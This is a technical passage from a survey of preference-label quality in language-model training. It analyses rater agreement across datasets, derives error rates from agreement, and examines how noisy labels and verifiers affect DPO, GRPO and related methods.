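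Developers can ask raters several questions about each pair, as in the public dataset MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts. A pool of 227 raters gave each pair four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Raters chose the better response overall, marking the preference as clear or slight, or declared a tie. They also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. About 26% of the overall labels are ties.

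Separate ratings let a rater record that one answer is friendlier but contains a factual error, which a single overall choice would hide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related proposal to give raters several written rules and collect a preference for each one.

In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five raters score each response in a pair separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference. In its successor, HelpSteer3, raters compare the two responses directly on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response they prefer and the size shows how strongly.

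### How often raters agree

Published agreement rates range from about half to nearly 100%, largely because the studies count different things. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations for testing chat models, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automatic method for generating preference data, measured agreement between people on 300 samples. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared MultiPref's raters with each other. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether HelpSteer3's raters agreed more when preferences were stronger. The table lists these results alongside the older figures for InstructGPT.

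| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | A separate group that took no screening test | 77.3% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Two raters who both named a winner | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Two raters, with a tie as a third possible verdict | 63% |
| *TaP* samples | Two people | Nearly 80% |
| MultiPref | Two experts, with a tie as a third possible verdict | 49.9% |
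| HelpSteer3 | One rater and the others, where the others all agree | 96–100% |

The two MT-Bench rows come from the same raters and questions, so the treatment of ties alone changes the agreement rate by 18 points. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two possible verdicts and about 33% with three. Kraus and Kroll therefore recommend chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% becomes a kappa of $(0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46$. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

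HelpSteer3's agreement figures are far higher than the rest, but they come from an easier test. Khorasani and colleagues held out one rater at a time and checked whether that person preferred the same response as the others. They used only pairs with at least three ratings where all the other raters agreed, which leaves out many contested pairs. When the others' average preference strength was at most 1.5 out of 3, the held-out rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time. Above 1.5, all 3,929 held-out votes agreed.

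Nearly 4,000 human judgements without a single dissent would be remarkable, and filtering before release may partly explain the result. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement. If Nvidia filtered HelpSteer3 similarly, the audit would overstate its raters' original agreement. The link between preference strength and agreement is more believable than the 100% agreement figure.

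### From agreement to error

An agreement rate is not an accuracy, but with some assumptions one gives the other. Suppose every pair has one correct label and each rater picks the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of everyone else. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for $e$, and assuming raters do better than guessing, gives

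$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 16% of pairs, since $(1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1})/2 \approx 0.16$. This is well below the 27% of pairs on which two labellers disagree, because a mistake by either one alone causes a disagreement.

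Majority votes quickly reduce errors that are independent between raters. If each rater is wrong 16% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time and the majority of five about 3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and that taking the most common label of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By a rough calculation, agreement would have risen to 78% if errors were independent and the researchers made them as often as the labellers. It is therefore plausible that the labellers' errors were independent.

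The formula also shows how much the HelpSteer3 test favours agreement. At 16% error, any two raters would agree 73% of the time, but if two raters already agree, the chance that a third sides with them is about 82%, which is still well below 96%.

The error rate varies with the difficulty of the comparison, however. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, which implies error rates of 11% and 23%. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same trained policy, the kind of pair that online training produces. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider two models of noise, one in which every label is equally likely to be wrong and another in which mistakes become more likely as the two responses get closer in quality.

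### The claim that 20–40% of labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat a much higher figure. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *RE-PO* that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern datasets "may be corrupted or inconsistent". They cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected noise rates from earlier work.

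Only one row of that collection covers human labels, and it gives a noise rate of 19–37% for MT-Bench. The other rows cover labels from language models or reward models. Gao and colleagues describe the human labels as crowd workers' preferences and define noise as disagreement with the ground truth. But MT-Bench's raters were mostly graduate students, and 19% and 37% are 100% minus their agreement rates of 81% and 63%. The range therefore appears to measure how often two people disagree with each other, rather than with a ground truth.

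If all of that disagreement came from independent mistakes, 81% agreement would mean that each rater is wrong about 11% of the time. The 37% can't go into the same formula, because it includes cases where one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie. The hardest summary comparisons suggest that some datasets may well have error rates above 20%, but the MT-Bench figures don't show that human labels are generally this bad.

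### When raters want different things

Even the lower estimate depends on each pair having a correct label. Suppose instead that no rater makes a mistake, but on 54% of pairs half of them want a short answer and half want a long one. Two raters agree on all of the remaining 46% and on half of the 54%, which gives 73% again. We can't tell this apart from a 16% error rate using the agreement rate alone.

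Zhang and colleagues found evidence that differences in taste are common. They counted a pair as divergent if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more causes of disagreement for each. The length and detail of the response contributed to disagreement in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Unclear requests contributed in 20% and 22%, and factual errors and garbled output in 14% and 24%.

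These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and raters may have had other reasons. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Even so, treating every minority vote as a mistake would clearly be wrong for much of this data.

The usual majority label is the same whether five raters split three to two or all agree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the fraction of raters who prefer each response. In the Bradley-Terry model, a three-to-two split corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. But if training uses only the majority label, a larger gap always lowers the loss on that pair.

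Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divergent pairs as on pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every individual label. The researchers then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models distinguished divergent pairs from agreed ones better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

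The fraction of annotators who prefer an answer doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. An even split could mean that everyone finds the two answers about equal, or that two groups strongly prefer different answers. Ratings of preference strength help separate these cases. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

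Not every disagreement is informative, however. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much personal judgement they require. Counting how many times a name appears in a document has one right answer, so if raters disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Judging whether a sentence is sexist depends partly on the rater's beliefs and experience, so the developer can learn something about the population from disagreement. But tired or careless raters make mistakes on both kinds of task.

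If groups of people want different things, the choice of whom to hire also affects the labels. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this as a minimum, since requiring agreement within each group leaves out harder pairs. But some of the disagreement may be chance, which makes it weaker evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Ignoring ties, if all four raters made independent mistakes 16% of the time, two unanimous groups would choose opposite winners about 7% of the time.

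### Noise and bias

Majority votes reduce label noise (error that varies at random from one pair to the next) but not label bias (error that consistently favours some feature of a response).

Suppose one answer is longer but worse, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it because it looks more thorough. A single label is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, so adding raters makes the error more consistent. If every rater chooses the longer answer, agreement is 100% and the formula above gives an error rate of zero, even though every label is wrong.

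The length of a response probably causes both bias and real disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters favoured longer responses overall, but they also found that people often disagree about how much detail they want. A developer who corrects for length across the whole dataset may therefore remove a real preference along with the bias.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also list confident wording among the superficial cues that affect preference labels, but they don't measure its effect. A rater who lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim may judge it by its tone.

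MT-Bench offers some indirect evidence that persuasion can change labels. The researchers sometimes showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Raters called its judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of these changes may have corrected real mistakes and others may have been deference to a fluent argument, but the percentages don't distinguish between them.

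Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. If a prompt contains a popular misconception, raters who share it may all choose the answer that repeats it over the one that corrects it. A model trained on their labels could learn sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Agreement rates can't reveal this problem, because the raters share the same misconception. A better test is to change only the opinion in the prompt, keep the two responses fixed, and check whether the raters' preference changes.

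The order of the responses can also affect which one raters choose. Jha reports that MultiPref's labels favour the second response by 1.78 to 1. Raters may tend to pick the second response, or the better response may have been shown second more often. Showing the same pairs in the opposite order would distinguish between these explanations.

### Auditing human labels

One of the most useful parts of an audit is showing some pairs to the same rater again after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order and the earlier choice hidden. The delay matters because a rater who remembers the first answer will look more consistent than they are. Two raters who share standards and make only random mistakes should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. If raters repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with each other only 73% of the time,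 the 12-point difference suggests they have different standards.

In one such test, for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of their earlier comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The Wilson interval is about 57% to 77%, which is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent, although each person contributed several. If every change had been a complete reversal, the formula would give an error rate of 20%. But some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to "about the same", which is a much smaller inconsistency.

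When shown the same comparisons again, participants stuck with 74% of the 46 choices they had marked "much better" but only 59% of the 29 marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference alone is weak evidence, but the much larger HelpSteer3 test found a difference in the same direction. The researchers then trained their model using only the "much better" labels, which gave them more consistent data but left out many of the close decisions that a model has to make.

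Catch items are an easy way to find careless raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, and included some pairs in which the responses were identical. In a preference task, a rater who strongly prefers one of two identical responses is probably not reading them. The same project also repeated pairs with the responses in reverse order. The similarity ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale, but preference ratings may not be as consistent.

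Neither test detects a bias that a rater shows every time. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model labelled sections of 50 research papers twice. It was more consistent than the human annotators, but the paper warns that it could have repeated the same bias in both rounds. To look for shared errors, the developer needs a different source of judgement, such as experts who can check the facts and haven't seen the original labels.

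Expert labels can be unreliable too. In one quality check in the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, but researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a single researcher's labels would have been a poor standard for judging the labellers. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. A sensible procedure is to have two experts label a random sample independently, record how often they agree, and then have them discuss their disagreements. Pairs on which they still disagree may have no correct label.

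The original labellers may have been aiming for something else. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave hired labellers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When choosing among four responses, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 38% on one task and 46% on another. Chance agreement would be 25%. If experts and labellers differ this much, the developer should check the instructions before blaming the labellers.

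All of this is much easier if the developer keeps every individual label and records who gave it. Jha could not compare groups of raters in two of the four datasets considered for the study, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and the HelpSteer2 release had merged its raters' scores. Individual labels also allow training methods such as *RE-PO* to estimate how reliable each rater is.

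## What wrong labels do to training

Suppose DPO trains on a single pair that comes up many times, and each time there is a 20% chance that the label names the wrong response as better. Let $g$ be the log-ratio gap, meaning the log-ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one. The average loss is then

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\beta g) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta g) = 0.8$, because the policy's implied preference probability then equals the share of correct labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means a gap of $\ln(4)/0.1 \approx 13.9$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the general rule that if a share $q$ of the labels favours a response, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(q/(1-q))/\beta$.

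At a gap of 13.9, the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one are about a million times the reference model's. Small changes per token can add up to this gap, since over a 300-token response it takes an average change of only about 0.05 in each token's log-probability.

With perfectly clean labels, $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it has no minimum at any finite gap. The weight on the pair shrinks from 0.2 at a gap of 13.9 to 0.01 at a gap of 46, but it never reaches zero.

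### Clean labels and the reference model

This is awkward because $\beta$ is supposed to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. In DPO the reference model appears only inside the gap, so it restrains the policy only if the gap converges to a finite value. With clean labels, a larger $\beta$ makes the updates shrink sooner but doesn't limit how large the gap can grow.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, limits the gap on the same verdicts. If a verifier gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the rewards differ by 1, so the solution to the shared objective has a gap of $1/\beta = 10$. The limit comes from the penalty, so GRPO has no limit either when a developer sets $\beta$ to zero.

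Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each pair a finite target. Cao and colleagues write the loss as $\big(g - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $g$ is now the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, clean labels lead to a gap of 5. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the best gap is 3, the weighted average of the two targets, $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-5)$.

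The evidence that this helps in practice is mixed. Cao and colleagues trained two chat models with each loss and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with reference answers. IPO's win rate was 2 to 3 points higher than DPO's when adjusted for length, but about 1 point lower without the adjustment.

The single-pair calculation also assumes that the pair's label changes from one appearance to the next. Most datasets have one fixed label per pair, so a wrong label is repeated on every pass. A model that could memorise the whole dataset would widen the gap in the wrong direction on each mislabelled pair, without limit. The gap stays limited because training stops after a few passes and because training on similar pairs, most of them labelled correctly, changes the same parameters.

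### Correcting for flipped labels

If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed this in 2024 as robust DPO. For a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the pair. At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$ on the given label and $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.33$ on the reversed one, which is subtracted. To see why this works, take a pair whose true ordering has loss $\ell_+$ and whose reverse has loss $\ell_-$. The label is right 80% of the time, so $\ell_+$ gets an average weight of $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33 = 1$, and $\ell_-$ gets $0.2 \times 1.33 - 0.8 \times 0.33 = 0$. The average is exactly the clean loss.

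But the clean loss has no finite minimum, and on an individual pair the correction makes this worse. The formula subtracts a term that grows with the gap, so the corrected loss can fall without limit. At a margin $\beta g$ of 5, ordinary DPO has almost stopped widening the gap, with a weight of 0.007, while the corrected loss still widens it with a weight of 0.34. If the label is wrong, the corrected loss keeps training the model to favor the worse response.

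Label smoothing is a milder alternative. It treats every label as having, say, an 80% chance of being right, which restores a gap of 13.9 on clean data. If 20% of the labels are already flipped, the effective share of right labels is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ and the best gap falls to about 7.5, so the policy still prefers the better response, but less strongly.

Both methods apply one error rate to the whole dataset. RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues introduced, estimates instead how likely each label is to be right. It starts with a reliability for each annotator, such as 0.9, and compares the annotator's label with the policy's current opinion. If the policy gives the labelled preference a probability of only 5%, the chance that the label is right is

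$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The loss then puts a weight of 0.32 on the label as given and 0.68 on its reverse. During training, the code moves each annotator's reliability towards the average of these probabilities over that person's labels.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on pairs from UltraFeedback prompts. The datasets of pairs don't record who made each label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one annotator's work.

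| Training loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO on one model and worse on the other. Nobody knows the true flip rate of this data, so these results may be due as much to a badly chosen rate as to the method.

RE-PO's 7-point gain on Mistral depends heavily on the starting reliability. With a value of 0.99 or 0.75 instead of 0.9, the win rate was about 31%, a gain of only 2 or 3 points. Cao and colleagues used the best value for their main results and compared the values on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

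The test on MultiPref is more relevant to human labels, because that dataset identifies its annotators and so lets RE-PO estimate each one's reliability. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. These gains are useful, but they don't show that RE-PO found mistakes. MultiPref's raters often disagree about matters of taste such as length, and RE-PO would treat an annotator with unusual tastes as unreliable. It would also treat a bias that the policy shares with most annotators as good labelling. RE-PO did recover known error rates when the researchers added artificial errors to GPT-4o's labels, but those errors were random.

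Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight the pairs, so they don't have to assume a flip rate. They translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then adjust the network so that the policy ranks the two responses consistently under both wordings. They report larger improvements at medium and high noise rates, again with labels flipped at random. Consistent rankings can still share a systematic bias, as repeated human labels can.

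### When a noisy verifier still improves the policy

In RLVR the verifier's errors change the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the outcome depends on one number,

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of right responses that pass, or one minus the false negative rate. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. The example verifier from the section on labelling pairs, which passes 90% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones, has $J = 0.85$.

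This difference matters because GRPO compares responses within a group. A right response earns an average reward equal to the true positive rate and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. Subtracting the group mean leaves the difference between them unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an average advantage gap of $J/\sigma$. At 20% accuracy, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier and about 2.05 with the example verifier. For a single prompt, Rad and colleagues then derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong response changes over training:

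$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses become rarer until they disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose when artificial errors left $J$ positive and fell when they made it negative.

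On this account, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues say that $J = 0.5$ requires roughly twice as many steps, but by their own equation the slowdown grows as the policy improves. If a verifier misjudges 25% of right responses and 25% of wrong ones, and the policy starts out wrong half the time, reducing the policy's errors to 10% takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Reducing them to 1% takes nearly five times as many. The delay grows because a noisy verifier keeps failing some right answers, which keeps the standard deviation large, whereas with a perfect verifier it shrinks as errors become rare and so enlarges the remaining advantages. A developer with a fixed compute budget could easily mistake this slowdown for a limit on how good the policy can become.

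The derivation assumes that every wrong response to a prompt has the same chance of passing. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, $J$ can be well above zero at the start of training and fall as the policy produces more answers of that kind.

A wrong answer key also produces errors that are correlated across attempts at the same problem, whereas people usually take "30% noise" to mean independent errors. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15 but the key says 12. The policy answers 15 on 40% of attempts, 12 on 10%, and something else on the rest. No right response passes and one in six wrong responses does, so $J$ is about −0.17 for this problem. If 30% of the problems in a dataset are like this and the rest are clean, the average $J$ is about 0.65, which looks safe. But on the affected problems, only the key's wrong answer is rewarded. Whether the policy still learns the right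 answers depends on how much its learning from the clean problems carries over, which the single-prompt equation leaves out.

### The dispute over training on wrong answers

Some experiments suggested that this carry-over, or something else about the models, makes wrong labels nearly harmless. In the most striking one, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems whose labels were all supposed to be wrong. Its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, was within 5 points of the score from training on correct labels.

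Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-checked those labels, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed an automatic comparison with the answer key. Eight of the first 20 they examined were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and some correct answers were in a form the checker didn't recognise.

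They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong labels with the lists using a symbolic checker, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still appeared wrong. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The removed labels are best described as right or doubtful, because GPT-5 Pro's lists may contain mistakes, but such a mistake would only discard a label that really was wrong. Keeping a right label would be a worse error. A manual check of 100 cases found no right labels among those kept, which puts the judge's error rate below roughly 3%.

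The 16.4% is oddly low compared with the first sample, in which 8 of 20 labels (40%) were right. The 95% interval for that sample is about 22% to 61%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If the filter missed some right labels, wrong labels would do more harm than Zhu and Kang report.

After GRPO on the remaining labels, all of them presumably wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems (both from American math competitions) than it did after training on clean labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

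The comparison with the box reward helps explain the earlier optimism. An untrained model loses many marks by presenting its answers badly, and almost any training that involves boxed answers fixes this. The model trained on wrong labels beat the original when each had one attempt at a problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Its training reward was two and a half times as high as in the clean run, because the wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make.

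Changing the algorithm didn't help much. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO. One used a correction that Cai and colleagues designed for verifiers with known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. Every variant ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels.

They also tested real human mistakes. BIRD is a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. One researcher corrected a sample of 600 training items and another checked each correction; 372 items (62%) needed changes. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than on the corrected ones. This is the most persuasive result in the dispute because it doesn't depend on artificial errors or on the behavior of a single model. The test questions had also been independently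 corrected, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the gap.

### How noise type, data and model change the damage

The disagreement is partly about how many labels are wrong. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. They found no harmless share of wrong labels, but the drop at the low end is small enough for another experiment to miss.

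The kind of wrong label also matters. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the policy can produce from those it can't. If no response ever matches the label, every response fails and the prompt is wasted ($J = 0$). If some responses match it, GRPO reinforces them and $J$ is negative. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error and measured its average accuracy over six benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

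| Share of labels wrong | Policy can't produce the wrong answer | Policy can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong labels that the policy could produce did more harm at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. In the middle rows, raising the share of labels that only waste their prompts from 10% to 50% lowered the average by 8 points, even though 400 right labels remained. This is harder to explain, because such labels should do no more harm than leaving their prompts out.

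With 4,000 problems and half the labels unreachable, the average was 40.5%. That run had 2,000 right labels but still did worse than the run with 720, possibly because each training batch held fewer useful prompts, which makes the updates noisier. Ordinary variation between runs may also explain some of the difference.

Other work makes it even less likely that the number of right labels is what matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on eight problems, gained 32 points on MATH-500 by the time its reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems had gained no more by the same step. Llama-3.2-3B gained about 11 points from eight problems before its reward levelled off, but needed at least 512 problems to improve much on other tests.

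The same difference between models appears with wrong labels. For Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles, test results got worse once at least half the prompts had corrupted labels. Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because the Qwen models had seen far more mathematics. Their evidence is fairly good because they could change the outcome with further training. After supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a Llama base model improved under noisy rewards, which it had previously failed to do, and extra pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect.

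So a strong model on a familiar task can tolerate a modest share of wrong labels, which is compatible with Zhu and Kang's results. Their claim that the earlier findings are invalid holds for the dataset they re-checked, but other reports of tolerance may still be right, particularly at low error rates or with errors that change from one response to the next. A developer can't count on tolerance in a new domain, where the model has weaker prior knowledge and the labels are probably worse.

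Replacing suspect labels looks more promising than adjusting the loss. Yang and colleagues replace a label with the policy's most common answer when that answer has become steadily more frequent and was also the most common in earlier rounds. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% for errors the policy could produce and from 36.1% to 44.9% for those it couldn't. It works because accuracy on mislabelled problems rises early in training, as it does on clean ones. The method relies on the right answer starting out more probable than the wrong label. This may not be true of labels like those in Zhu and Kang's dataset, which were the model's own mistakes.

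In the same comparison, a method that used no labels and always rewarded the majority answer reached 36.9%. Training on labels that were half wrong therefore helped this model no more than training without labels.

### DPO and online training with the same errors

The rule of thumb is to use DPO only when the pairs are clean, which implies that wrong labels hurt DPO more than they hurt online reinforcement learning. None of the studies discussed here tests this by training with both methods on the same task with the same errors.

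Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, where they corrupted 20% of the training signal for each method. For GRPO, they trained Gemma-3-1B on grade-school mathematics problems and disturbed the reward ranking of the responses. Accuracy was 47.2% before training, 48.3% after training with clean rewards and 47.3% after training with corrupted ones. The corruption removed nearly all of the gain, but the gain was only about 1 point, and results varied by almost as much between runs.

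The DPO experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and general chat data, with mismatched responses and flipped labels in 20% or 40% of pairs. The best method drops pairs whose updates conflict with the rest of the batch. The model trained this way chose the preferred response in 56.8% of test pairs after clean training and 52.0% at 40% corruption. Guessing would give 50%. The GRPO and DPO experiments used different models, tasks, types of error and measures, so their results can't be used to rank GRPO against DPO.

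Zhu and Kang's 1.5-point loss in accuracy at 10% noise isn't directly comparable to a result that Cao and colleagues cite from Gao and colleagues, in which 10 more points of label noise lowered win rate by tens of points. Accuracy and win rate aren't on the same scale. A slight fall in quality across all answers can turn many narrow wins into losses while hardly changing the number of mathematics problems answered correctly.

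Theory gives some reason to doubt that the two methods differ much in which verifiers they can learn from. Take one right and one wrong response to the same prompt, and suppose the verifier's errors are independent. If the two get different verdicts, the chance that the right response is the one that passed is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR}) + \text{FPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}$$

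where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This exceeds one half exactly when $J$ is above zero, so DPO on verifier-labelled pairs has the same threshold as GRPO. Pairing also filters out some errors, since a reversed pair requires the verifier to be wrong about both responses at once. A verifier that is wrong 25% of the time on each kind of response still puts 90% of these pairs in the right order. For the example verifier with $J = 0.85$, the figure is 99.4%. Its bad pairs are mostly ones with two wrong answers, and robust DPO, which corrects for reversed labels, does nothing about those.

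A wrong answer key removes this protection, because its errors aren't independent. The verifier marks every correct response to the problem as wrong, so any pair that contains a correct response ranks it below a wrong answer. GRPO on the same problem rewards the same wrong answer.

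## Building a fixed set of pairs for DPO

DPO can make a policy worse even when every label is right. The outcome also depends on which responses the pairs compare, how often each comparison occurs and which models wrote the responses. In offline training, the developer has to decide all of this before training starts.

### How DPO can lower the average reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The starting policy gives each response a probability of one third, so its average reward is 1. The policy has only one trainable parameter, $\theta$, which makes the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1.

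A positive $\theta$ favours A over B, and a negative $\theta$ does the opposite. No value of $\theta$ ranks the responses in their true order of B, A, C. Language models have a similar problem, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and can't adjust each response's probability separately.

Suppose the data contains 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of B with C and 50 of A with C. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so A beats C 73% of the time, for example. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest where

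$$50\,[\sigma(1) - \sigma(\theta)] \;-\; 5\,[\sigma(2) - \sigma(-\theta)] \;-\; 10\,[\sigma(1) - \sigma(-2\theta)] = 0$$

The brackets compare A with C, B with C, and B with A, in that order. Each is the better response's true win rate minus the win rate that the policy implies. The last has a weight of 10 instead of 5 because $\theta$ moves A and B in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes twice as fast as the gap between either one and C.

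At the start, $\theta = 0$ and the three terms are 11.6, −1.9 and −2.3. The 50 comparisons of A with C outweigh the rest, so $\theta$ rises to 0.40. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 33% to 21%, and the average reward falls to about 0.90. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the terms at the start are 2.3, −3.8 and −4.6, so $\theta$ falls to −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

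Random label errors don't cause the failure. If the better response were labeled as preferred in every pair, the same calculation would give an average reward of about 0.85 with the unbalanced counts and 1.31 with the balanced ones. A lack of coverage doesn't cause it either, since the starting policy gives all three responses equal probability and the data includes every comparison. Changing the loss to IPO only makes the failure less severe, with an average reward of 0.97 on the unbalanced data.

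Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this failure if the rewards are correct and training finds the best available policy. Leaving the policy unchanged gives a reward of 1 with no penalty, so a policy with a lower average reward can't be optimal. This guarantee is weaker with a learned reward model because its rewards may be wrong.

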